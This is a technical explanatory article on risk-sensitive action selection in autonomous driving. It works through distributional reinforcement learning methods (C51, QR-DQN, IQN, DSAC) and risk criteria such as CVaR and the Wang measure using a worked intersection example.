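# Risk-sensitive action selection from learned return distributions in autonomous driving

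## Choosing a driving action when the outcome is uncertain

Risk-sensitive action selection chooses an automated vehicle's next action by weighing how bad the possible outcomes are and how likely each one is, instead of considering only the average outcome. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Such a program ordinarily estimates one number for each action, the average total reward that follows it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) describes how to estimate the whole probability distribution of that total instead, which lets a planner take account of the bad outcomes as well as the average.

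A car reaches an intersection without traffic lights as another car approaches on the crossing road. The first car, whose actions the planner chooses, is the *ego vehicle*. The planner can go now or wait. Going saves a few seconds if the other driver yields but may cause a crash if not, and the planner cannot tell from the sensor data which kind of driver this is. Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2019) simulated almost exactly this situation in *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty*. Before each run, they randomly made the other drivers either "passive" or "aggressive", with equal probability, and did not give the planner this label. The aggressive drivers did not brake for a car in their lane.

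Such ambiguity also occurs on real roads. On June 3, 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. Cruise's software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other vehicle went straight and struck the Cruise car's rear side. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), this was the only such incident in over 123,560 driverless turns of that type, and the police put most of the fault on the other driver.

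### The decision as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model such problems as a *Markov decision process*, which Sutton and Barto's standard textbook introduces in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the world is in some *state* s and the planner picks an *action* a. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (the "Markov" part), and the planner receives a *reward* r, a number that scores the step. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021), the state includes the position, speed and heading of the ego vehicle and of every other vehicle in view, and the actions are stop, cruise and go.

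Rewards arrive throughout the drive, so the planner needs a total. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the drive, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Bernhard and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95 and had the planner act every 0.2 seconds. A reward two seconds (ten steps) ahead therefore counts for about 60% of its undiscounted value, and a reward ten seconds ahead for about 8%.

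A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for each state. Even under a fixed policy the return differs from one drive to the next, because the traffic differs. Z(s,a) stands for the *return distribution*, the probability distribution of the return after taking action a in state s. The *Q-value* is its mean:

Q(s,a) = E[Z(s,a)]

The standard rule, *risk-neutral selection*, takes the action with the highest mean return:

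a* = argmaxₐ Q(s,a)

In the intersection example, the state does not include the other driver's type, so the planner has to treat the type as part of the randomness in what happens next. Bernhard and colleagues handled this by training the learner on encounters with many drivers of both types, so that its estimates reflected how often each type appears.

### How an average hides a crash

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that driving rewards commonly combine safety, efficiency and comfort into one weighted sum, which loses the order of priority among them. Bernhard and colleagues used a simple single-number reward of 100 for reaching the far side, −1,000 for a collision, and −5 for every step to discourage delay.

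Suppose that going now gets the ego vehicle across in four seconds if the other driver yields, but carries a one in twenty chance of a collision two seconds in. Suppose also that waiting for the other car to pass is perfectly safe but adds three seconds. With those numbers, a γ of 0.95 and steps of 0.2 seconds, the returns are as follows.

| Action | What happens | Chance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
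| Go now | Other driver yields, across in 4 s | 95% | −26 |
| Go now | Collision after 2 s | 5% | −670 |
| Wait | Other car passes, across in 7 s | 100% | −66 |

All the returns are negative because the step penalties outweigh the discounted reward for arriving. The mean return is about −59 for going and −66 for waiting, so the risk-neutral rule selects going, and would do so until the chance of a crash passed 6%. The small time savings from nineteen safe trips outweigh one crash, and the resulting mean of −59 looks much like the return from a slightly slow but harmless trip. Discounting makes the problem a little worse by reducing the penalty for a crash two seconds away from 1,000 to 630.

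Agents trained in simulation do behave this way. Hoel and colleagues trained a simulated truck to cross an intersection where buildings or other obstacles hid the crossing road, with a reward of 10 for getting across and −10 for a collision. Traffic was sparse, so the policy with the highest mean return was to drive through at full speed whenever no car was in sight. That policy crashed in 10.8% of the test runs. The rate overstates what would happen among human drivers, because the researchers programmed the crossing cars to ignore the truck to make differences between policies easier to see. Despite the crashes, the policy was close to optimal for the reward it was trained on.

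Published rewards are often more lenient still. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of nine published reward functions for which they could compute both totals, seven gave the crash the higher score. They then found the success rate p at which driving and staying parked come out equal, by solving

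G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the undiscounted total reward of a trip. From p they worked out how many kilometres per collision each reward function would tolerate. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest of them would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. Those functions date from 2021 or earlier, but the pattern has not gone away. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only the first two of these and scoring a parked car at zero, driving beats parking once 29% of trips succeed. The full reward has further terms for speed, progress and comfort, so this figure is only rough.

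A better reward can make driving safer. In the intersection example, a collision penalty of 10,000 lowers the tolerable chance of a crash from 6% to 0.6%. In simulated traffic, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that extra risk terms in the reward cut the collision rate at one traffic density from 42.5% to 35.5%, and that a fuller version did better still. However, Knox and colleagues note that a car that still drives badly may correctly learn from a heavy penalty that it should not move at all. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

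Increasing the penalty also doesn't stop the planner from averaging over outcomes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that an agent maximising its expected return is indifferent between a sure 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a case where the average favours the gamble, a reliable 5 against an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model risk aversion by passing the total through a curved utility function, so that losses weigh more than equal gains. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward, meaning one number per step that depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce the ranking of all policies that such a curve produces. For any single deterministic policy, some reward makes it the best, but this is little help to a designer who is still looking for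 the cautious policy.

### Learning the distribution, then choosing

Bernhard and colleagues proposed to leave the reward alone and change the last step. Their method has two parts. First, in simulation, a network learns the return distribution Z(s,a) for each action, with risk-neutral selection throughout training. Then, when the vehicle acts, the planner replaces the mean with a *risk criterion* ρ, a function that turns a distribution into one score:

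a* = argmaxₐ ρ(Z(s,a))

The usual choice for ρ is Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. In the example above, with α at 5%, going now scores −670 and waiting scores −66, so the planner waits. The learned distributions and the reward are unchanged.

A learned return distribution often already contains the information needed to recognize danger. Just before one crash, the distribution learned by Hoel and colleagues' risk-neutral agent showed negative returns at quantile levels below about 10%, but the agent used only the mean, which hid this risk. Bernhard and colleagues see another advantage in applying the risk criterion only after training, because an operator could then change it to suit the traffic without retraining. They concede, however, that a criterion not used in training can lead to choices that are inconsistent from one moment to the next.

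A tail criterion can still give a rare event too little weight, as the Cruise case shows. A penalty of 1,000 that occurs once in 123,560 turns lowers the mean by 0.008, while a single step of delay carries a penalty of 5. Averaging over only the worst 1% of those turns would still combine one crash with more than 1,200 uneventful turns. Conditioning on the state could help, because a left turn in front of a vehicle doing 40 mph in a turning lane is far more dangerous than the typical left turn. A planner benefits from a return distribution only if the distribution for that state reflects the danger.

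### Randomness in the traffic and gaps in the model

The effect of risk-sensitive action selection depends on which kind of uncertainty the return distribution captures. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the traffic itself. At an intersection with a blocked view, a car may or may not be about to appear, and more training data cannot settle which will happen on a given occasion. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's limited data or imperfect training, and more data does reduce it. Hoel and colleagues give the example of a planner that has trained only on normal driving and then meets a speeding driver. They tested this with a related agent that had trained on crossing cars at up to 15 m/s. The agent had a clear view of the road, so hidden cars played no part, and its collisions rose sharply as the top speed of the crossing cars was raised in steps to 25 m/s.

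Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, separate the two with a standard identity. Let M stand for the unknown true model of the traffic. Then

Var(Z) = E_M[Var(Z|M)] + Var_M(E[Z|M])

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the spread of returns that remains even when the model is known, averaged over the candidate models. The second term, the epistemic part, measures how much the mean return varies across the candidate models.

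The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the planner can observe. Uncertainty about whether another driver is aggressive counts as aleatoric only because the state omits that fact about the driver. The two kinds also mix in practice. Bernhard and colleagues ran a version of their intersection in which every other driver was of the same, fully predictable type. The learned distributions still had some spread, which they attributed to flaws in the learning, such as too little exploration.

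A single network that learns Z(s,a) gives one estimate of the randomness in the traffic, with no indication of how accurate it is. This matters most for crashes. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Human drivers average about one fatality per 100 million miles. A risk criterion therefore relies on the part of the distribution with the least data.

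*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in planning a driving route from a fixed dataset. The dataset covered ordinary road well but held only a few observations of a hazard on the shorter route. One agent estimated the crash probability from those observations, treated the estimate as exact and applied CVaR. It was unsafe while observations of the hazard were scarce. A second agent also used CVaR but kept the whole set of crash probabilities compatible with the data, and it avoided the shorter route from the start. Once there were enough observations to estimate the probability accurately, the first agent avoided the shorter route too.

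Several kinds of evidence help show how well the two-step idea works. Theory can establish what a planner actually optimises when it applies a risk criterion at every step. Simulations can count crashes and delays in scripted traffic, and audits such as *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) can check learned distributions against what happened. Trials on physical vehicles can test whether the method works with real sensors and brakes, and studies of human drivers can measure how cautious people are, but neither covers nearly enough miles to assess the rarest crashes.

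## How a vehicle's return distribution is learned

Each drive gives only one return, so estimating the distribution of returns directly would take a great many complete drives from every state. Reinforcement learning avoids this by using the estimate for the next state to update the estimate for the current one. Distributional methods extend this approach from the average return, which standard methods estimate, to the whole distribution.

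### The Bellman equation, with and without averages

The ordinary rule is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The average return from here equals the average reward for this step plus the discounted average return from the next state s′, where the vehicle takes action a′:

Q(s,a) = E[r] + γE[Q(s′,a′)]

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out:

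Z(s,a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′,a′)

The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on can all vary.

In the intersection example, suppose the ego vehicle has been going for one step of 0.2 seconds and still cannot tell whether the other driver will yield. From there, the return is −22.5 with 95% probability and −700.4 with 5% probability. The distributional equation multiplies each return by 0.95 and subtracts the step penalty of 5. This gives −26.4 and −670.4, the two possible returns for going now, with the same probabilities. The ordinary equation applies this calculation only to the mean, which changes from −56.4 to −58.6.

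If the policy stays fixed, repeating this update makes the estimates converge on the true distributions. Bellemare and colleagues proved this by showing that each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of candidate distributions to at most γ times what it was. They measured distance with the *Wasserstein metric*, which compares the returns of two distributions at matching quantile levels.

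The guarantee weakens when the program also improves its policy as it learns, because the means still converge but the distributions may not. For example, when the choice is between a sure 0 and a coin flip for +1 or −1, the means are equal, so a risk-neutral rule may pick either. Bellemare and colleagues constructed a tie-breaking rule that switches between them every round, so the distribution for the preceding state alternates forever between "always 0" and "+1 or −1". This doesn't affect a planner that uses only the mean, but one that averages the worst half of returns computes 0 in one round and −1 in the next.

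### Fixed returns: C51

A neural network outputs finitely many numbers, so the designer must choose which numbers represent the distribution. C51, an algorithm by Bellemare and colleagues, fixes 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and has the network output a probability for each.

Training uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A slightly older copy of the network predicts the return distribution for the next state. The program then applies the Bellman equation, multiplying each return by the discount factor γ and adding the reward. The results rarely match the 51 fixed values, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest values. With γ at 0.95 and no reward, for example, a return of 6.0 becomes 5.7, which lies between 5.6 and 6.0. C51 gives three quarters of the probability to 5.6 and a quarter to 6.0, which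 keeps the mean at 5.7 but adds a little spread. Training then moves the network's predicted probabilities toward this target distribution by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification.

The fixed range is awkward for driving. To cover the intersection example, it would have to run from about −1,000 to 100, which puts the 51 values 22 apart. The returns for a clean crossing (−26) and for waiting (−66) would then be less than two intervals apart. C51 also counts any return below the range as the lowest value, so setting that value too high makes the worst crashes look milder than they are.

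### Fixed quantile levels: QR-DQN

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which reverses C51's approach by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns only the mean return. For each action, the network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N and each estimating the return at a fixed quantile level. The experiments used N = 200, which gives levels of 0.25%, 0.75% and so on up to 99.75%. The designer no longer has to guess the range of returns in advance, because the estimates can move to fit the data.

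The number of levels limits how rare an event the network can represent. A crash with a one-in-twenty chance determines the ten lowest of the 200 estimates. A crash less likely than one in 400 falls below the lowest level, so even a perfectly trained network would leave it out of every estimate, and therefore out of their mean.

Each estimate θ has to settle at the return for its own level τ, although the program sees only one sampled target at a time. The *quantile Huber loss* achieves this with a lopsided penalty. Let u be the gap between a target and the estimate:

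u = r + γθ′ − θ

where θ′ is one of the estimates for the next state. The loss is

ρ(u) = |τ − 1{u<0}| · L(u)

L(u) = ½u² if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − ½κ) otherwise

The term 1{u<0} equals 1 when the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise, so targets above the estimate get weight τ and targets below it get weight 1 − τ. Dabney and colleagues' prose swaps the two weights, but their formula matches the version given here, as does the restatement in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). L is the Huber loss, which is quadratic within κ of zero and linear beyond it.

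Suppose the network is estimating the 10% and 2% quantiles of the return from going now, both estimates are −60, κ is 1, and the learning rate is 10. Both possible targets are more than 1 away from −60, so L has a slope of ±1, and each update moves the estimate by 10 times that update's weight.

| Quantile level | Move if the other driver yields (target −26.4) | Move if the cars collide (target −670.4) | Average move per update |
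|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.0 | −9.0 | +0.5 |
| 2% | +0.2 | −9.8 | −0.3 |

The other driver yields in 95% of cases, so the 10% estimate rises until it reaches −26.4. Trained on the same data, the 2% estimate falls to −670.4. Both are correct, since 5% of outcomes are crashes. In general, the estimate for quantile level τ stops moving when the upward and downward pulls balance. If a share p of the targets lies below the estimate, the pulls balance when p(1 − τ) = (1 − p)τ, which means p = τ.

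Once the gap between the target and the estimate exceeds κ, its size no longer affects the update. A crash at −670 moves the estimate no more than one at −100 would, whereas the squared-error loss used for means produces updates proportional to the gap. Low quantiles can therefore take a long time to learn. If the 2% estimate falls by an average of 0.3 per update, it needs about 2,000 updates to go from −60 to −670, and about 100 of those must be crashes. This count is only an illustration, because real training uses a different step size and updates similar states together.

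QR-DQN compares every estimate for the current state with every estimate for the next one, which makes 40,000 pairs per recorded step. Dabney and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated maze with wind and random moves. They held the policy fixed, measured the true distribution from 1,000 runs, and trained 32 quantile estimates for 10,000 episodes. The learned distribution moved steadily closer to the true one. This confirms that the method works for a fixed policy in a small maze, which is a much easier problem than learning to drive in traffic.

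### Any quantile level: IQN

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed list of levels. Their network, IQN, takes the level τ as an input along with the state and outputs the return at that level for each action. It turns τ into 64 cosine values, passes these through a small layer, and multiplies the result by the features it has computed from the state. The quality of the distribution depends on the network's size and the amount of training rather than on a preset number of levels.

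Each update draws some quantile levels at random for the current state and some for the next state, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. In tests on six Atari video games, drawing eight levels for each state gave most of the long-run benefit. On all 57 games, IQN matched in 100 million frames the performance QR-DQN reached in 200 million.

A planner can query any level, which is convenient for risk-sensitive driving because it can request more of the low ones. However, training draws levels uniformly, so it rarely samples the lowest. With eight draws per update, only about one update in thirteen includes any level below 1%, so the network has to rely largely on what it has learned at neighbouring levels.

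### A risk-neutral driver's future

The Bellman equation needs an action a′ for the next state, and the choice of a′ determines what the learned distribution means. C51 and QR-DQN pick the action with the highest mean:

a′ = argmaxₐ E[Z(s′,a)]

IQN's training rule also allows other criteria for choosing the next action, but its results on the 57 games use the mean. The distribution for an action therefore describes the returns if the vehicle takes that action now and acts risk-neutrally from the next step on. This matters for *execution-only risk selection*, Bernhard and colleagues' approach of adding the risk criterion only after training.

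In the earlier example, waiting meant waiting until the other car had passed. A real planner that acts every 0.2 seconds decides only whether to wait for one more step. If that step changes nothing at the intersection, the risk-neutral driver would then go, since going has the higher mean. The learned distribution for waiting is therefore the distribution for going one step later, which is −30 with 95% probability and −642 with 5%. With α at 5%, waiting scores −642 and going scores −670. The planner still waits, but the margin is only 28 points and comes entirely from discounting a crash that the cautious vehicle would never have. An extra penalty of 30 for standing still would reverse the choice.

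A designer can instead pick a′ by CVaR inside the training target, which changes the quantity that the network learns.

### Continuous steering and acceleration

All three algorithms output a separate set of numbers for each action, which works for a few discrete actions such as stop, cruise and go. Steering angle and acceleration vary continuously, so the possible actions cannot be listed and compared. The usual solution is to train two networks, a *critic* that estimates the return from a state and an action, and an *actor* that takes a state and outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

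Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, gave this design a distributional critic. Their algorithm, DSAC, assumes that returns follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, so the critic outputs only a mean Q and a standard deviation σ. It belongs to a family of "soft" methods that add a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, which helps it explore. The target for the critic is

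y = r + γ(Z(s′,a′) − c·log π(a′|s′))

where c sets the size of the bonus. The learned spread therefore includes the effect of the bonus and of the policy's own randomness, as well as the uncertainty in the traffic.

The critic adjusts its two outputs to make the sampled targets as likely as possible. Up to the learning rate, the updates are

change in Q ∝ (y − Q)/σ²

change in σ ∝ ((y − Q)² − σ²)/σ³

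The standard deviation σ grows when targets fall farther from the mean than expected and shrinks otherwise. DSAC was designed mainly to reduce overestimation by dividing the update to the mean by σ². Q-learning tends to overestimate because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance, and the error then passes back from state to state. In DSAC, doubling σ cuts the step for the mean to a quarter, so the estimate changes more slowly where the targets are noisy. Duan and colleagues calculated that this divides the overestimation by σ². On the hardest of their simulated robot tasks, a running humanoid, DSAC's return was 20% higher than that of SAC, the standard soft algorithm, which learns only means.

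Squared errors can make the σ update explode, so DSAC clips the target to within a set distance of the mean when it updates σ. A rare crash produces the kind of target that gets clipped. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the clipping distance grows with the learned spread. *FastDSAC* (2026), which adapts the algorithm to humanoid robots, gives three standard deviations as the typical setting.

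In the intersection example, the true standard deviation of the return from going now is about 140. If the program clips at three of that state's own standard deviations, the σ update settles at about 42. The Gaussian formula then gives about −146 for the mean of the worst 5% of returns, while the true value is −670. Even the correct σ would give only −348, because a symmetric bell curve cannot represent a small, separate cluster of crashes. Both estimates are still worse than the −66 for waiting, so the planner would correctly wait, but they understate the danger by hundreds of points.

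### Distributions that serve only the average

The clipping does little harm to DSAC as its designers use it, because σ plays no part in choosing actions. The actor maximises

E[Q(s,a) − c·log π(a|s)]

The 2023 version replaces the sampled target in the mean update with its expected value, which makes the update similar to SAC's. It also trains two critics and uses whichever gives the lower mean. *FastDSAC* keeps both changes.

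*Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios* (Duan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) brought this line of work to driving. Its policy controls steering and acceleration on a simulated four-lane highway modelled on a 32 km stretch of road in China. The reward is −5,000 for a collision, for leaving the road, or for changing lanes twice in quick succession. Their stated reason for learning the distribution is to reduce overestimation, and their actor maximises the mean plus the randomness bonus. A small chance of a −5,000 outcome therefore affects the policy only through the mean, as it would in an ordinary planner.

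The policy averaged 113 km/h in 100 test drives, about 11 km/h faster than the surrounding traffic, and earned roughly three times the return of plain DSAC. The higher return came from a better way of feeding the positions of nearby vehicles into the network. Both versions used the same kind of distributional critic, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning a distribution helps, and neither is a test of risk-sensitive driving.

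Learning a distribution can improve even a policy that acts only on the mean. C51 beat DQN on 50 of 57 Atari games while choosing actions by their mean returns. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including steadier training targets and the extra predictions the network has to make. A learned distribution can also guide exploration. Mavrin and colleagues trained QR-DQN in the driving simulator CARLA with an exploration bonus for actions whose upper quantiles were widely spread. The agent reached near-optimal safety rewards about twice as fast as standard QR-DQN. The researchers had to shrink the bonus over time because the spread during training mixes real randomness with estimation error.

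Whether a driving system is risk-sensitive depends on the rule that selects its actions, and a system can be called "distributional" without being risk-sensitive. Li and colleagues use the same two-network structure as DSAC, with quantile critics in place of the Gaussian one, but their actor maximises CVaR averaged over several critics. That actor also supplies the next action in the training target, so the learned distribution is of returns under a policy that remains cautious. With this target, one more step of waiting in the intersection example would score about −66 instead of −642.

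## Risk criteria and how they change the chosen action

Risk criteria differ in how much weight they put on an action's bad outcomes. In the intersection example, now with rounder numbers, suppose going has a 97% chance of a clean crossing, which returns 80, and a 3% chance of a collision, which returns −1,000. Waiting always returns 40. The mean return is 47.6 for going and 40 for waiting, so the risk-neutral choice is to go.

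### A reweighted mean of quantiles

Most criteria that researchers apply to learned return distributions are *distortion risk measures*, which share one formula. Let q(τ) be the quantile function, so that q(0.1) is the return at the 10% level. Then

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ q(τ) dg(τ)

A distortion risk measure scores an action by a weighted average of its return quantiles. The *distortion function* g sets the weights. It rises from 0 to 1, and g(p) is the share of the total weight on the worst fraction p of outcomes. If g(p) = p, every quantile counts equally and the score is the mean. *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* (2026) lists Value at Risk and CVaR (under the name TVaR) as distortion risk measures.

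The IQN paper by Dabney and colleagues describes a way to represent risk preferences that comes from economics. Menahem Yaari's 1987 alternative to expected utility theory distorts the probabilities of payoffs instead of applying a nonlinear utility function to the payoffs.

Going has only two outcomes, 1,080 apart, so its score under any of these criteria is

score(go) = 80 − 1,080 · g(0.03)

Each criterion in effect replaces the 3% crash probability with another number. The planner goes if that number is below 40/1,080, or 3.7%.

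The planner can also estimate the same score by sampling. It draws a level τ uniformly between 0 and 1, takes the quantile at level h(τ), where h is the inverse of g, and averages over many draws. In the table, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and η sets the strength of the distortion.

| Criterion | Weight on the worst fraction p, g(p) | Quantile level to read, h(τ) |
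|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | τ |
| Value at Risk (VaR) | 0 below α, 1 from α upward | α |
| CVaR | p/α, up to a maximum of 1 | ατ |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) |
| Power, with η = −k | 1 − (1 − p)^(1+k) | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+k)) |
| Cumulative prospect weighting (CPW) | inverse of h, no simple formula | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) |

### Value at Risk and CVaR

VaR is the return at one quantile level α. With α at 0.1, going scores 80, because crashes fill only the lowest 3% of outcomes and the 10% level lies among the clean crossings, so the planner goes. The score would still be 80 if a crash returned −1,000,000, or if the crash probability were 9%, which would lower the mean return of going to about −17. In this example, a planner using VaR at 0.1 accepts far more danger than one using the mean.

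Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori explain in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that VaR can miss rare, large losses because of how it is defined. VaR at 5% is the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases, although people often describe it as the largest. Their example is a portfolio that nearly always earns a little and very rarely loses a great deal, for which VaR can show no risk at all. Going at the intersection has the same pattern of returns, so VaR can miss its risk too.

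CVaR averages the whole tail:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(τ) dτ

With α at 0.7, the worst 70% of outcomes consist of the 3% that are crashes and another 67% that are clean crossings. The score for going is (0.03 × −1,000 + 0.67 × 80)/0.7, or 33.7, and the planner waits. With α at 0.1, clean crossings make up only 7 of the 10 percentage points, the score falls to −244, and the planner again waits. Under CVaR the planner waits at any α below 0.81, while under VaR it waits only at levels below 0.03.

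Many papers describe CVaR as the mean of the returns below VaR, and Bernhard and colleagues print it that way. That definition fails for go-or-wait choices. With α at 0.7, VaR is 80, and the only returns below 80 are crashes, so the formula gives −1,000. If the formula also includes returns equal to 80, it covers every outcome and gives the mean, 47.6. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, fix this by counting only as much of the boundary outcome as the tail has room for. With v standing for VaR,

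CVaR = (E[Z · 1{Z ≤ v}] − v · (P(Z ≤ v) − α)) / α

where 1{Z ≤ v} is 1 when the return is at most v and 0 otherwise. In the example this is (47.6 − 80 × 0.3)/0.7, which is 33.7 again. The definitions agree when returns vary smoothly, but a crash makes a jump in the distribution.

### The Wang measure and its sign

The Wang measure shifts every quantile level by a fixed amount, η, on the standard normal scale. With η = −0.2, a draw of 50% becomes 42% and a draw of 4% becomes 2.6%, which falls in the 3% of outcomes that are crashes. Crashes then make up 4.6% of draws instead of 3%, so going scores 29.9 and the planner waits. Unlike CVaR, the Wang measure gives every quantile some weight, including the best ones.

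A negative η is therefore risk-averse when the shift applies to quantile levels, as it does in IQN. Bernhard and colleagues print the shift on the cumulative distribution instead:

F′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(F) + β)

As printed, the equation lowers the probability of every bad outcome when β is negative. With β at −0.2, the crash probability falls from 3% to 1.9%, going scores 59.8, and the planner chooses to go. But the same paper states that the measure moves the mean of a normal distribution by β standard deviations, and that driving became conservative when β fell below −0.4. Both statements hold only if the shift applies to quantile levels. Most likely, the experiments were right and the printed equation has the wrong sign.

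Both sign conventions for the Wang parameter are common. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how they are related by writing each sampling rule as the inverse of a distortion, since undoing a shift of +0.2 takes a shift of −0.2. Positive values are cautious in *RiskQ* (2023), which deals with teams of learning agents, and in *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (2021). Copying a Wang parameter from one paper into another's formula can turn a cautious planner into a risk-seeking one.

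### Power and prospect weighting

The power measure is easy to interpret when k is a whole number. With η at −1, the score is the expected return of the worse of two independent drives, because g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² is the chance that at least one of them falls in the worst fraction p. Going scores 16.2, so the planner waits. With η at −2, the score is the expected return of the worst of three drives. Positive values of η are risk-seeking. They use h(τ) = τ^(1/(1+η)) and give the expected return of the best of several drives.

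CPW comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles. Dabney and colleagues set η to 0.71, the value an earlier study found to match human choices most closely. They use the formula as the sampling map h and report that it reduces the influence of both tails. With this map, only about 0.75% of draws land on the crash, so going scores 71.9, and the planner would still go at crash probabilities up to 8.8%.

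Prospect theory, in which people give rare events too much weight, applies the formula in the opposite direction, to the probabilities. This raises the 3% crash probability to 7.6% and gives going a score of about −2. A planner that samples with CPW(0.71) is therefore not imitating human caution about rare crashes, wherever its parameter came from.

| Criterion | Weight on the 3% crash | Score for going | Choice | Highest crash probability at which it goes |
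|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0% | 47.6 | Go | 3.7% |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0% | 80 | Go | 10% |
| CVaR, α = 0.7 | 4.3% | 33.7 | Wait | 2.6% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 30% | −244 | Wait | 0.37% |
| Wang, η = −0.2 | 4.6% | 29.9 | Wait | 2.4% |
| Power, η = −1 | 5.9% | 16.2 | Wait | 1.9% |
| CPW, η = 0.71, as in IQN | 0.75% | 71.9 | Go | 8.8% |

Bernhard and colleagues used CVaR at 0.7 and Wang at −0.2 in their driving tests. Both settings are mild, lowering the acceptable crash probability by about a third.

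### Computing the score from a network

If QR-DQN has learned the example perfectly, the lowest six of its 200 estimates for going are −1,000 and the other 194 are 80. The mean is the average of all 200. CVaR at 0.7 is the average of the lowest 140, and CVaR at 0.1 is the average of the lowest 20. VaR at 0.1 is 80, because it lies at the boundary between the 20th and 21st estimates, which are both 80.

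For the other measures, the planner multiplies the i-th lowest estimate by g(i/200) − g((i−1)/200) and sums the results. Under Wang at −0.2, the lowest estimate gets a weight of 0.88% and the highest 0.28%, compared with 0.5% each in the plain mean. *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* instead approximates each weight by multiplying the width of the step by the slope of g at a point inside it. The approximation is close for mild distortions but less accurate in the tail for strong ones. With the slope taken at the midpoint and a shift of 0.8, which that paper uses as an illustration, the lowest of 200 estimates would get a weight of 3.4% instead of 3.8%.

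With IQN, the planner estimates CVaR at 0.1 by averaging predicted returns at quantile levels sampled uniformly between 0 and 0.1 instead of between 0 and 1, without changing the network. Dabney and colleagues use 32 samples per decision and report, from an informal check on video games, that the number of samples made little difference.

Sampling noise can matter a great deal when one outcome is far worse than the rest. In the example, each of the 32 draws that lands on a crash lowers the score for going by about 34 points. With α at 0.7, the true score is 33.7, so the planner should wait. But it takes two crash draws to bring the average below 40, and there is a 60% chance of getting one or none. The planner would therefore go more often than not, and could switch its decision at the next step with new draws. With α at 0.1, the chance of the same error is about one in 6,000, because nearly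 a third of the draws land on a crash. Reading a few hundred fixed, evenly spaced levels removes the randomness with little extra computation.

### The same choice with a larger crash penalty

In the go-or-wait example, CVaR has the same effect as a higher penalty for crashing. As long as the crash probability p is below α, the score is

score(go) = 80 − 1,080 · p/α

so each crash counts 1/α times, and the highest crash probability at which the planner goes shrinks in proportion to α. It is 3.7% for the mean, 2.6% at 0.7 and 0.37% at 0.1. A risk-neutral planner that received −C for a crash would score going at 80 − p(80 + C). The two scores are equal when

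C = 1,080/α − 80

which is 1,463 for α at 0.7 and 10,720 for α at 0.1. The probability p has dropped out, so one penalty reproduces CVaR's score for every crash probability up to α. A designer who faced only this choice could raise the penalty and never learn a distribution.

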